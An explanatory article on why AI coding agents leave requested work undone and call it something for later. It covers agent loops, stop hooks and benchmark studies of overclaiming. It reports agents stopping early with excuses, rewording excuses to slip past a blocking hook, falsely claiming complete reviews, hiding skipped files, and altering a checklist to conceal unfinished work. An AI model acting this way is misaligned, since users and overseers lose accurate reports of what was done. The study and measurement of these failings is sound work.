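# Why AI coding agents put work off until later

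## What deferral is, and how a coding agent comes to stop

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands, and it decides when it is finished. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI all work this way. A programmer types a task in ordinary English and, minutes or hours later, gets back changed code and a short written report. Many programmers complain that these agents do part of the task and write that the rest "can be handled later", belongs in "a follow-up PR" (a pull request, which is a set of code changes submitted for review) or is "out of scope". Deferral is this habit of leaving requested work undone and presenting it as something for later.

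Suppose a programmer at a file-sharing company asks an agent to add passphrase protection to shared links, with tests and documentation. The agent writes the code that stores a passphrase and checks it when somebody opens a link, but it writes no tests or documentation. With the code in this state, the run can end in four ways.

| Ending | What the agent writes to the user |
|---|---|
| Honest split | "The link code has no test setup, and building one would double the size of this change. Should I do it now or in a second PR?" The user picks the second PR. |
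| Deferral | "Passphrase protection works. Tests and documentation can be handled in a follow-up PR." |
| Silent omission | "Shared links now ask for a passphrase, which the server stores as a hash." |
| False completion claim | "I added passphrase protection, wrote the tests and updated the documentation." |

An honest split is ordinary good practice, since teams often have reasons to spread work over several PRs. It differs from a deferral because the user or team decides on it, rather than the agent alone. The developer who blogs as yunjeongiya makes the same distinction in a standing instruction that tells Claude Code to ask the user if a task really needs splitting, and not to settle on "later" by itself.

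When an agent defers work, it acknowledges the gap, so a user who reads the whole message learns that the tests are missing. After a silent omission, the user has to compare the result with the original request to find the gap. With a false completion claim, the agent has told the user that the missing work is done. Real reports also mix these, for instance with "done" in the first line and a postponed item in the last. Because of these differences, we may learn little about deferral from a study that counts false completion claims.

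An agent can also defer work in the code itself by leaving a placeholder, which is code that stands in for an unwritten part, such as an empty function or a comment reading "TODO: test expired links". Human programmers did this long before agents existed. Researchers use the term self-admitted technical debt for shortcuts that programmers acknowledge in the code, with comments such as TODO, FIXME or "temporary". If an agent leaves a placeholder and doesn't mention it in its report, users can see that the work was deferred only if they read the code. For anyone who reads only the report, the missing work is a silent omission.

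### The loop, and what ends it

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. The software around it, the harness, does everything else: it supplies instructions and tools, handles memory and applies any stopping rules. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for OpenAI's agent, and the other products follow much the same steps:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model.
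2. The model responds either with a request to use a tool ("run this command") or with a message for the user.
3. If the model requested a tool, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again.
4. If the model produced only a message, the loop ends. The user sees the message and has control again.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a request to fix the failing tests in one file. The model's first response runs the tests, and three fail. Its second reads the relevant files. Its third edits the code and runs the tests again, and all three pass. Its fourth reports the fix in a sentence and requests no tool. The lack of a tool request is the only sign that the run is over. If the second response had been just "I have found the likely cause, and the fix can go in the next PR", the loop would have ended there too. Anthropic's software labels a normal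 finish "success" and uses error labels only for crashes and runs that hit a step or spending limit, so a deferral would ordinarily be labeled a success.

GitHub's *The agent loop* says most directly that the model decides when to stop, and it calls the program that runs the loop "purely mechanical." GitHub's software always emits one signal when the loop ends, which means only that the agent is idle. It emits a different signal when the model explicitly marks the task as complete, which may never happen in an ordinary chat session. In GitHub's unattended "autopilot" mode, if the model stops without marking the task complete, the program inserts a message telling it to stop planning and start implementing. Presumably GitHub's engineers added this message because they had seen enough early stops to justify it.

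A small agent shows most clearly how little is needed for the model to end a run. In *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, Valente (2026) built a teaching agent called Ark, whose whole loop takes 18 lines of code. The model ends the run by requesting an action named "finish". The harness then checks that the proposed changes are well-formed enough to apply, but this doesn't establish that they do everything the user wanted. One of Valente's ten test tasks was to rename a function throughout a small program. The agent changed the definition and the test it could see, missed other places that used the old name, and stopped. The visible tests passed, but the hidden ones failed.

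That agent may not have noticed the remaining uses, and plenty of unfinished work probably has the same cause. Deferral is harder to explain as an oversight, because an agent that writes "the documentation can follow later" has just mentioned the documentation, so it didn't stop because it had lost track of it.

In ordinary use, the same model that did the work judges when to stop. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026), an ordinary loop ends when Claude judges that it has completed the task or needs more context. That judgement may be unreliable. In its work on long-running agents, Anthropic found that agents asked to evaluate their own output tend to praise it confidently, even when a human can see that it is mediocre.

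Users can take part of the decision to stop away from the working model. One tool for this is a stop hook, a script that runs when an agent tries to finish and can log the attempt or send the agent back to work. Claude Code's /goal command builds on it. The user writes a completion condition, and each time the agent stops, a second model checks the conversation against that condition. If the condition is unmet, the agent continues, with the second model's reason as guidance. OpenAI offers a command of the same name in Codex. Anthropic explains that the second model runs no commands and opens no files, and judges only what has appeared in the conversation. It could catch an openly stated deferral fairly easily, but it might miss a false claim that the work is complete.

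### Why "later" is doubtful

A colleague who says "I'll write the documentation tomorrow" will still be there tomorrow and will probably remember saying it, but an agent may not be there, or may not remember.

The first difficulty is that the agent can't start its own next turn. Bolin uses "turn" for everything from the user's message to the final reply, which is the useful sense for discussing deferral, while GitHub uses it for a single call to the model. After the final reply, the agent does nothing until something starts it again, usually a new message from the user. So when an agent says "this can be handled later", in practice the user will usually have to ask for it again.

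The second difficulty is memory. Valente explains that language models are stateless, meaning they keep nothing between calls, so the harness must resend any information the model needs. The amount it can resend is limited by the context window, which is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. When a long session approaches that limit, Claude Code replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early on may be lost. A new session starts with a fresh context window, so the agent has no record of what an earlier agent said it would do unless someone wrote it down.

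There are a growing number of exceptions. A user can resume an old session with its history intact. Claude Code can also save notes for itself, including notes on ongoing work, but only when it judges that they will be useful in a future conversation. A user can also schedule a reminder or have a prompt repeat at intervals, and the built-in repeating prompt begins with an instruction to continue any unfinished work from the conversation. This comes close to giving deferred work a set time, but someone has to set up these session tasks, they run only while the program is open and idle, and recurring ones expire after seven days.

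*Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) recommends a simpler method for work that takes several days. The agent records its current status, completed tasks and failed approaches in a progress file, which it reads at the start of each new session. A postponed item in this file has a fair chance of getting done. An item mentioned only in a closing message depends on the user remembering it, and one left only in a TODO comment depends on somebody opening the right file.

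### Where a habit could come from

An agent's behaviour can have several origins, and the proposed causes of deferral involve different ones. Developers train the underlying model in stages. The sequence below is simplified, because companies repeat and mix the stages and publish few details.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus, which includes public code, its comments and the discussions around it. The model has no task to finish at this stage. If programmers often write "TODO: add tests" under a new function, it learns that pattern too.

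The next stage is preference training, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human labellers compare the model's outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of answers they favoured. Because people are slow and expensive, developers normally use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which then scores answers in bulk.

The training stage closest to an agent's daily work is reinforcement learning on graded tasks. The agent attempts a task, a grader scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Anthropic defines a grader as "logic that scores some aspect of the agent's performance". It may be a test suite, a human or another model. A grader that only runs tests will not detect missing documentation. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent gets a high score without doing what the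 score was meant to measure, for example by writing the expected test answers directly into the code.

After training, the harness also shapes a model's behaviour. It adds the product's own instructions, which may encourage small or thorough changes, and sets the reasoning effort, which governs how much the model thinks before and between actions. Anthropic suggests the lowest level for jobs like listing files and the highest for problems with many steps. The same model can therefore stop at different points in different products, and a user who sees only the final message cannot tell which layer was responsible.

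### The stop and the wording

An explanation of deferral has to cover both why the agent stops with work remaining and why it describes the stop as a postponement. The stop and the wording can vary independently. In the passphrase example, the agent stopped at the same point in all three bad endings but described the stop differently each time. An agent can also use the wording of postponement without stopping, as when it writes "TODO" in a function, carries on, and fills the function in ten minutes later.

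Mishra-Sharma writes that current models can show "agentic laziness", sometimes finding an excuse to stop before they finish a complex task with many parts. His sample excuse is "It's getting late, let's pick back up again tomorrow?" An agent does not get tired in the evening, so the late hour cannot be why it stopped. The wording probably comes from human text, but the stop needs another explanation. Inability was apparently not the cause, since Mishra-Sharma reports that an agent sent back and asked whether it is really done will admit that the work falls short and continue.

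A 2026 blog post by yunjeongiya sets out a popular explanation of deferral with three causes. The blogger runs 16 Claude Code sessions in parallel and had grown tired of lines like "This part can be handled in the next PR." The first proposed cause is training data. Open-source code is full of TODO comments that stay for years or vanish by accident, and a model trained on it picks up the habit. The second is human ratings. If raters favour long, confident, agreeable answers, a well-phrased reason for postponing may score better than a blunt "I did not finish this". The third, which the blogger gives most weight, is that reviewers notice excess work more easily than missing work. They see at once that an agent has changed too many files, but a missing piece may come to light weeks later or never, so doing too little is safer.

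This is a hypothesis, and the post is fairly open about that. Its author, who wrote it with the AI model Claude Opus 4.7, calls the causal chain from unrewarded work to deferral "a synthesis across studies, not one end-to-end proof". The author found no direct measurement showing that preference training rewards narrowing a task, and no clean baseline for judging whether AI defers more than human programmers do. The explanation leaves out context limits, effort settings and the harness's instructions.

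The three causes also explain different parts of the behaviour. Training data explains the agent's wording well, but less obviously explains why it stops. The fact that missing work can go unnoticed could explain why it stops, but gives it no reason to mention the gap and, if anything, favours silence. Ratings might help explain either.

The post also conflates two of the endings. It cites an Anthropic experiment in which models that had learned to flatter users went on to alter a checklist to hide an unfinished task, and says this maps "disturbingly well" onto the line about the next PR. But that line discloses the unfinished work, so evidence that training can produce a false completion claim does not yet show that it produces deferral.

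## How often agents leave work undone, and what they say about it

Researchers have measured silent omissions and false completion claims far better than deferral. False completion claims are fairly easy to count, because researchers can check the agent's final report against a log of its actions. To count deferrals, they have to list everything the user asked for, find what is missing and judge whether the agent had a good reason to put it off. The nearest thing to such a count comes from one engineering team's logs.

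### Postponements in one team's logs

In April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip maker AMD, complained on Claude Code's public issue tracker that the February updates had made the product unusable for complex engineering. Her team works on open-source compilers for AI and had been running more than 50 agent sessions at once. According to vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, her evidence came from 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls, recorded between January and early April.

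Ben Vanik, who works on the same compilers, had written a stop hook for these sessions that sent agents back to work if they used a phrase such as "good stopping point" or "future work". It caught 173 phrases in the 17 days after March 8, with a peak of 43 on March 18.

The hook sorted the phrases into five groups. *Agent Scope Evasion*, an anonymous web page on knowledge-space, has the only published counts for each group that are easy to find, and it attributes them to Laurenzo's complaint.

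| Group | Example | Count | What the agent is doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership dodging | "not caused by my changes" | 73 | Declining to fix a problem it has found |
| Permission-seeking | "should I continue?" | 40 | Stopping early with a question |
| Premature stopping | "good stopping point" | 18 | Stopping early, perhaps with a deferral |
| Known limitations | "future work" | 14 | Usually deferring |
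| Session length | "continue in a new session" | 4 | Deferring |

These counts add up to 149, so 24 of the 173 are unaccounted for. Only "future work" and "new session" phrases are clearly deferrals, and they make up 18 of the 149, or 12%. The share would be 24% if every "good stopping point" were also counted.

Ownership dodging, by far the largest group, is hard to classify. If a user asks an agent to get all the tests passing and the agent dismisses one failure as an old problem, it has left requested work undone. But if the user asked only for a new feature, the agent may be right to report the old failure and leave it alone. Permission-seeking is also ambiguous. Asking whether to split the work could be the start of an honest split, but asking "should I continue?" is an unnecessary stop if the user has already asked for the whole job.

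According to the audit, the hook fired zero times before March 8. That would be strong evidence of a sudden change if the hook had been running since January, or if someone had searched the older logs for the same phrases. Neither is clear from the published account. Claude Code runs stop hooks live, once per turn, according to Anthropic, so a hook records nothing about sessions before it was installed. People also tend to write a hook like this after running into the problem. If Vanik did so in early March, the count is zero only because the hook did not exist yet.

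The ratio of files read to files edited, also from the audit, gives some reason to suspect this. It was 6.6 in early February, 2.8 between February 13 and March 7, and 2.0 after that. Anyone can calculate this ratio from old logs, so here the comparison over time is sound. Most of the fall came before March 8. If agents were already working much less carefully in late February, it would be odd for them to have used none of the listed phrases until March 8.

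The count of 173 also comes without a total to compare it with. According to vibecodehq, the team sent about as many prompts in March as in February, but requests to the model rose 80-fold, partly because the team had chosen to run more sessions at once. More sessions mean more stops, which would produce more of these phrases even if the agents' habits had not changed. The hook may also have counted the same missing work several times, because an agent it sent back could try to stop again with another excuse.

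A list of phrases also misses any excuse that isn't on it. knowledge-space claims that agents reword blocked excuses, so that blocking "pre-existing" leads to "this falls into a separate refactor", and blocking that leads to "deferred for a future session". The page gives no data for this, but if it is right, the hook undercounts excuses, and the excuse an agent uses is weak evidence of why it stopped.

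Laurenzo had Claude Opus 4.6 produce the statistics on its own failings by analysing its session logs. Hook firings and file reads are simple to count, and others could check the counts. The choice of which numbers to compare, and over which dates, deserves more caution. Still, the model's performance had clearly declined that spring, and Anthropic later traced the decline to three problems, including a lower default reasoning effort.

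The audit is good evidence that agents doing serious work say they are putting work off, sometimes many times a day, but it doesn't give a rate per task. The hook looked only for particular phrases, so it would have missed any agent that dropped the work and either said nothing or said everything was finished.

### Gaps that agents leave out of their reports

A benchmark called OverclaimBench tests for those less visible endings. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five jobs that involved reviewing a collection of files. The jobs were to turn a software team's backlog into a planning brief, check a set of mathematical proofs, carry out a security audit, review an infrastructure configuration, and decide whether a payments service was ready for release.

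The agents in this study could do everything the prompt asked, whereas earlier researchers had often broken a tool or withheld a file to see whether an agent would hide the problem. The files fit within every model's context window, so lack of room cannot explain why an agent skipped one. Each commercial model ran in its maker's product, such as Claude Code or Codex, and the four open-weight models, which anyone can download, all ran in Claude Code. Most models attempted each job 20 times. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three jobs that involved code, which left 1,140 runs in all.

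The researchers checked automatically which files each agent had looked at. They leniently counted a file as covered if the agent had seen a single line that appeared in no other file. They then gave a separate model the agent's final reply, any saved report and the list of skipped files, and had it label how the agent had described the gap. The three labels match three of the endings in the passphrase example fairly well. An "explicit overclaim" is a false completion claim, an "omission" is a silent omission, and an "admission" is any disclosure of the gap, including a deferral.

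Agents skipped at least one file in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of these incomplete runs, the agent either claimed the review was complete or didn't mention the skipped files. The table gives the results for each model, with percentages rounded.

| Model | Runs with skipped files | Of these: gap admitted | Gap unmentioned | Complete review claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 17% | 19% | 64% |
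| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82% | 10% | 56% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 33% | 8% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 15% | 22% | 63% |
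| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 18% | 9% | 74% |

An agent that wrote "I can review the remaining files later" would have disclosed the gap, so its run should count as an admission. Admissions make up 152 of the 1,140 runs, so agents deferred the skipped files in at most 13.3% of runs. The true figure is probably lower, because an agent can also say which files it didn't read without mentioning reading them later. At least on these tasks, agents hid missing work much more often than they postponed it. The prompts asked agents to report how they had scoped their reviews, which users seldom do, so agents may disclose less in ordinary use.

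The table also suggests that whatever makes an agent stop early does not by itself determine what it tells the user. Grok-4.6 and GPT-5.6-terra skipped files in the same share of runs, 82%. When they did, Grok admitted the gap more than twice as often as terra, and terra claimed a complete review more than three times as often as Grok. Claude Opus 5 always either admitted the gap or denied it.

Smyth and colleagues planted between one and four defects in each collection and recorded which lines an agent had to see to find them. Agents that covered every file missed 32.4% of the defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2%, about 1.8 times that rate, and those that left the review incomplete without saying so missed 42.0%.

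Agents that admitted the gap at least warned the user, but they had the highest miss rate, 76.8%. This is partly because many admissions came from the proof-checking job, where the defects were hard to find.

Some of the false claims may be honest mistakes. Many of the agents handed part of the review to subagents, which are agents that the main one starts and directs, and the main agent may have believed what they reported. In a second experiment, Smyth and colleagues required subagents in half of 1,200 runs and prohibited them in the other half. Agents that had to delegate covered more files, but when their reviews were incomplete, they failed to disclose this in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Trust in subagents cannot explain all the false claims, though, because agents that did all the work themselves also made them.

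The 67.9% may not hold for coding in general. The researchers made the tasks demanding, with large collections and defects spread over several files, because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have made the results worse for Anthropic's models. Most importantly, the agents were reviewing files. An agent that writes a feature without tests can more easily see what is missing, and name it as a next step, than an agent that skips a file in a review.

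The lenient rule for counting a file as covered hides some incomplete work. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also found agents that fabricated accomplishments or presented them misleadingly. Smyth and colleagues note that METR saw more cheating on its hardest tasks.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) looked at everyday programming instead, using SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. They drew 500 sessions at random and took one suitable report from each where possible, which gave them 435 reports. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the records of what the agent had done, and a second verified the labels. In 162 reports (37.24%), at least one claim was false or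 went beyond what the records supported.

That is a broader failing than leaving work undone. In one case, a developer's program could not find its database tables. The agent added code to create them and reported that this would ensure they existed. But the code discarded every database command it was supposed to run, and when the developer restarted the server, the same errors appeared. The agent had done the requested work, but incorrectly. In other reports in the 37.24%, the agent may have finished all the work and only given a faulty technical explanation.

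Yang and colleagues also studied a separate set of 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were inaccurate or unsupported. Of these, 69.3% overstated the success of the task. This category includes both claims that the work is complete and claims that it behaves correctly, as in the database case, so the share that concerns missing work is presumably smaller.

A deferral would rarely appear in either set, because the agent has accurately reported the unfinished work. When users discovered a problem afterwards and disputed a claim, sorting it out took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and nearly 13 minutes of recorded agent time. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% in other sessions.

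### Placeholders in the code itself

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) took working programs and emptied some functions, leaving only the first line, which names the function and its inputs. They then gave agents a detailed description of each missing function and asked them to write it. A model compared 2,517 of the results with the original human code and assigned each result one of ten labels, including one for placeholders.

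The judge was supposed to label code "incomplete" if at least one function was still a placeholder. This label took priority over every other label, even if the code also differed from the human version in other ways. It is therefore a sensible way to look for deferral in code, but Patel and colleagues do not report how often the judge used it.

A count of placeholders would have been less informative than it seems, because the study kept agent code only if it passed the program's existing tests, and a program with an empty function will often fail them. The judge could find only the placeholders that the tests had missed. The comparison with human programmers would also have been lopsided. The human code was the finished code from before the researchers emptied it, so it was complete by definition. We cannot learn from it how often a person given the same assignment would leave a TODO.

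The main part of the study has some bearing on what happens later. The researchers gave agents a follow-up task to complete on top of either the agent's version of the code or the human one. Agents usually solved fewer tasks when they built on agent code, by as much as 13.1 percentage points, although they did as well or better in four of the 16 comparisons. Patel and colleagues also examined 262 cases where the follow-up had worked on the human code but failed on the agent code, and the two versions differed in more than style. In 85.9% of these cases, the second agent left the difference unchanged.

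Nobody had told the second agent about the difference, and the judge blamed it for the failure in only about a fifth of the cases. But this should discourage anyone who hopes that the next agent will notice a leftover and clean it up. The second agent will probably do the task it was given, which doesn't include a placeholder nobody mentioned.

### Whether newer models do this less

The more capable models in OverclaimBench often left less work undone. Claude Fable 5 covered every file in 47% of its runs, and the less capable Sonnet 5 in 25%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol did so in 41% and GPT-5.6-luna in 22%. But in the controlled experiment on subagents, Smyth and colleagues found that the more capable models in either family were no more likely to tell the user when they had skipped something.

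This comparison covers models of roughly the same generation, so it doesn't show a trend over time. Smyth and colleagues offer one clue about change over time. OpenAI had found that an older model, o3, made false claims about its own actions, and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after this work, yet in OverclaimBench they misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. The training did not solve the problem, but it may have helped. Nobody has run a GPT-5.6 without it for comparison.

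The best evidence on change over time comes from Tang and colleagues, who examined 20,574 real sessions with coding agents. Inaccurate reports about the agent's own work made up 22.58% of the episodes in which an agent went against what the developer wanted, and Yang and colleagues note that this share has grown. The share could have grown without inaccurate reports becoming more frequent, if agents got better at following instructions but no better at reporting.

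AI companies have begun to track the same failing. Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in the system cards for its Claude 5 models, which describe each model's tests and risks. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the unwanted behaviours in its coding traffic. A deferral would pass these checks, so a company could improve its scores by training a model to write "the tests can follow in the next PR" instead of falsely claiming to have written them. Users would then see more deferral, but they would know that the work was unfinished.

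There is no good evidence that models up to GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 had become more open about unfinished work, and hardly any evidence either way on deferral. OverclaimBench does not cover GPT-6, which Yang and colleagues have already used to build an automatic detector of unfaithful reports. On the reports they tested, the detector scored about 13 percentage points higher than the same model given a simple request to look for unfaithful claims, on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Detectors like this could make it much easier to compare model generations, but only on false or unsupported claims.

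### The missing counts

Nobody has yet counted deferrals per task. A proper count would list the parts of each request, such as the code, tests and documentation in the passphrase example, then check whether the agent delivered each part and, if not, what it told the user. The resulting rate would not depend on how many sessions a team runs or which phrases a hook looks for. The count would also measure separately how often an agent drops a part and how often it tells the user when it does.

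The researcher would also have to decide which postponements were justified. If the tests need a password that the agent doesn't have, the agent is right to leave them and say so. knowledge-space describes a house rule that accepts five reasons for leaving a bug unfixed, including missing data, a design decision that people need to make, and a fix that spreads to more than ten files. The rule does not accept "complicated" or "pre-existing" as reasons. Other teams would accept different reasons, but a list of this kind would keep justified postponements out of the count.

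Part of this would take little work. OverclaimBench already has 152 runs in which an agent disclosed a gap, and rereading them would show how many present the unread files as work to do later. That would replace the upper limit of 13.3% with an actual figure, though still only for file reviews.

The human baseline is harder to measure. Published code has usually been through review, and a reviewer may have sent it back for missing tests, whereas an agent's first attempt hasn't been reviewed. For a fair comparison, programmers would have to do the same tasks as the agents, with the same instructions, and submit their work when they considered it finished. They would also need a realistic reason to stop, since a paid participant with one task and a free afternoon may finish more than an employee with five other things to do.

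The first proposed cause is that agents imitate the programmers whose code they learned from. If that were the only cause, agents should put work off about as often as those programmers do in similar circumstances. A much higher rate would mean that something else was adding to the habit, and a much lower rate would mean that later training had removed some of it.

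## Learning from human code that postpones work

In pretraining, a language model predicts the next token of a text, which is a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model to make the token that came next slightly more likely. The model scores best when its probabilities match how often people write each token. Suppose programmers continue a certain kind of half-built function with "TODO" a fraction *q* of the time, and the model gives "TODO" the probability *p*. The model's average penalty is −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*), which is lowest when *p* = *q*. If people write "TODO" there 5% of the time, the model learns to give it a probability of about 5%.

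In the same way, the model learns to predict "temporary fix" above a workaround and "I'll add tests in a follow-up PR" at the end of a pull request. Its score at this stage doesn't depend on whether anyone finishes the software, so if a programmer gave up halfway, the best prediction is unfinished work.

Even so, a model that only imitated people wouldn't postpone work exactly as often as they do, because products differ in how they turn probabilities into text. A model that always wrote its most likely token would never write a "TODO" where 5% of programmers leave one, but would always write one where 60% do.

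### Habits in the weights and copying from the context

A model stores what it learns in training in its weights, billions of numbers that stay fixed while an agent works. But each prediction also depends on the text the model is given, including the open file, the conversation and the agent's own earlier messages. An agent that opens a file with "TODO: add tests" under every function is more likely to write the same line under a new one, even if it learned no strong habit of doing so in training. Users can change the text the model reads by cleaning up a file or starting a new session, but they can't change the habits stored in its weights.

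In *Are Prompt Engineering and TODO Comments Friends or Foes?*, OBrien, Biswas and colleagues (2024) studied how GitHub Copilot, an older tool, handles TODO comments. Copilot wrote code with the symptoms of self-admitted technical debt "both prompted and unprompted". The prompted cases suggest that it was influenced by the context, and the unprompted cases suggest a habit learned in training, although a file can suggest a shortcut without containing a TODO. Copilot could also repay such debt automatically in some circumstances. A TODO in the context therefore doesn't always lead to more postponement, because the model may treat it as an instruction.

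Agents that work together could also pick up postponement from each other. If one agent's report leaves the documentation for later, a teammate that reads the report has an example of postponement in its context. A researcher could test this by giving two groups of agents the same task, showing only one group such a report, and comparing how often each group postpones its own documentation.

### How long "later" lasts among people

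Human code contains many examples of postponed work for a model to imitate. In 2014 Potdar and Shihab studied self-admitted technical debt, which is code that programmers acknowledge in comments to be incomplete or temporary. They found it in 2.4% to 31% of files in four large open-source projects, including Eclipse and Chromium OS. Experienced developers introduced most of it, and the amount did not correlate with time pressure or code complexity. Leaving such comments seems to be normal practice among competent programmers, so they would appear in the good code a model is trained on as well as the bad.

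Human programmers often come back to work they postponed. In *An Empirical Study On the Removal of Self-Admitted Technical Debt*, Maldonado, Abdalkareem and colleagues tracked comments that admit to postponed work in five projects. Developers removed most of these comments, and the one who removed a comment was usually the one who wrote it. The median time to removal ranged from about 18 to 172 days, depending on the project.

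However, a comment can disappear without anyone doing the work. In *Was Self-Admitted Technical Debt Removal a real Removal?*, Zampetti, Serebrenik and Di Penta (2018) checked what had happened to the code around 1,691 removed comments in the same five projects. The totals below add up their counts for each project.

| What happened when the comment vanished | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody deleted the whole class (a larger unit of code) | 500 | 30% |
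| Somebody deleted the function | 236 | 14% |
| The function stayed exactly as it was | 176 | 10% |
| Somebody changed the function | 779 | 46% |

In the top two rows, which make up 44% of the total, the comment probably disappeared by accident, because the code it referred to no longer existed. Zampetti and colleagues summarise this share as 20% to 50% across projects, although their own counts run from 26% to 60%. Developers mentioned the removal in the commit message, the short note saved with each change, in only about 8% of cases. At most, somewhat under half of these removals were repairs.

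Many TODO comments are hard to act on. In *What Makes a Good TODO Comment?*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) examined 2,863 TODO comments from popular Java projects and judged 46.7% of them low quality, for instance because they were too vague to tell a reader what to do. On average, 166 days passed before somebody removed a TODO. Wang and colleagues chose popular projects partly because they expected better comments there, so comments in other public code may be worse.

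A model's training data may show even less follow-through than these numbers suggest. If the model learns from files as they stood on one particular day, the data includes TODO comments but not whether anyone later did the work. Long-lived TODOs are also overrepresented, because one that stays in a file for a year is 365 times as likely to be there on a random day as one that its author resolves after a day. Companies publish little about how they prepare code for training, and a corpus with full edit histories would show more of the follow-through. Still, a model could plausibly learn from snapshots that programmers postpone work without learning that they often come back to it.

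All of this research concerns comments in code. An agent's closing message is more like a pull request description, and none of these studies measures how often people promise a follow-up PR in those descriptions.

### Whether agents leave more TODOs than people

For *TODO: Fix the Mess Gemini Created*, Al Mujahid and Imran (2026) searched public Python and JavaScript code for comments that mention an AI tool and found 6,540 different ones. Of these, 96 also contained a marker such as TODO or FIXME, and 81 remained after the researchers removed false hits. When they sorted the 81 by kind of debt, 17 of them, or 20.98%, concerned testing, compared with 2.09% of the debt comments in an earlier collection. Both percentages are shares of debt comments. They don't measure how many postponed tests the code contains, so they don't support some readers' conclusion that AI-written code has ten times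 as many as human code.

So the percentages describe the mix of complaints, not how many there are. Most of the quoted comments read like a person writing about AI code, as in "TODO: test this Copilot generated code". Developers may well mention Copilot because they haven't checked its code yet, which alone would raise the share of complaints about testing. There is also no sign that debt increased overall, since 1.47% of the comments mentioning AI had a debt marker, while the earlier research had found debt in 1.86% of comments.

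*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) is the best direct comparison so far. Kraishan analysed 7,708 PRs by five agents and 1,225 by people, all opened between December 2024 and July 2025. The human PRs came from projects that agents also contributed to. He measured the combined number of TODO-style markers and lines longer than 120 characters per 100 added lines. OpenAI's Codex had a lower rate than the human programmers. When one Codex PR and one human PR were paired at random, the human PR had the higher rate 19 percentage points more often than the Codex PR. Devin's rate was slightly lower than the humans', and Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were about level with them.

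The combined count is hard to interpret, because Codex might simply write shorter lines. Comment habits also complicate it, since the median Codex PR contained no comments and therefore could not contain a TODO comment. But Claude Code commented about 8% of its lines, against none in the median human PR, and still did no worse than people on the combined count. Users also choose which tasks to give agents, and they may favour small, well-specified ones. With these reservations, the comparison does not support the idea that agents leave more TODOs in code than people do. It covers agents from 2025 and does not include their closing messages.

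The differences between products are hard to explain by imitation alone. The companies presumably trained their models on much of the same public code, so we would expect the agents to have more similar habits, unless users gave them very different work.

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study that people also cite on this question, but it offers less relevant evidence. The researchers ran automatic code checkers on 302,579 changes marked as involving an AI assistant. Depending on the assistant, between 7.5% and 14.8% of changes introduced at least one problem. (Secondary accounts give 15% to 29.1%, which does not match the paper's current text.) In the latest version of each project, 22.7% of the problems remained. But the checkers detected problems like unused variables and careless error handling, and the researchers explicitly excluded missing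 documentation and inadequate tests, which agents often postpone. They also had no human baseline, because they could not reliably tell which other changes were made without AI.

Agents can leave technical debt without flagging it, and a count of TODOs would miss this debt. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) describes agents that ignore an existing function and write another that does the same job. If someone later fixes a bug in one copy, the bug may remain in the other. Reviewers reacted neutrally or positively to these PRs, so they evidently didn't mind the duplication or didn't notice it. This "silent" debt is more like a silent omission than a deferral.

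In *Decalage* (2026), small language models wrote programs from a requirements document, and more than a quarter of their functions were stubs, meaning functions with no real content. Most stubs were empty. Qwen 3B left fewer empty functions than the other models but more with a note like "in a real implementation". Such notes appeared in 4.8% to 9.9% of its functions. That phrase sounds as if it came from a programming tutorial. The empty functions need another explanation, which may be that models this small couldn't write the code. These models are far weaker than the ones behind commercial agents, so the rates don't apply to those agents.

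### Whether AI debt returns through training data

Some people think imitation creates a feedback loop in which agents learn from people to postpone work, they add more postponed work to public repositories, and the next generation of models learns from those repositories. For this to happen, agents must postpone more than people do, the postponed work must stay in the code, companies must train on that code without filtering it out, and the new models must behave worse as a result.

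There is evidence only that agents' code stays in codebases. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) found that lines written by agents were not significantly more likely to disappear than lines written by people, although they needed bug fixes at a 49% higher rate. Kraishan's comparison suggests, if anything, that agents leave fewer TODOs than people. If so, the same loop would make TODOs rarer in future training data.

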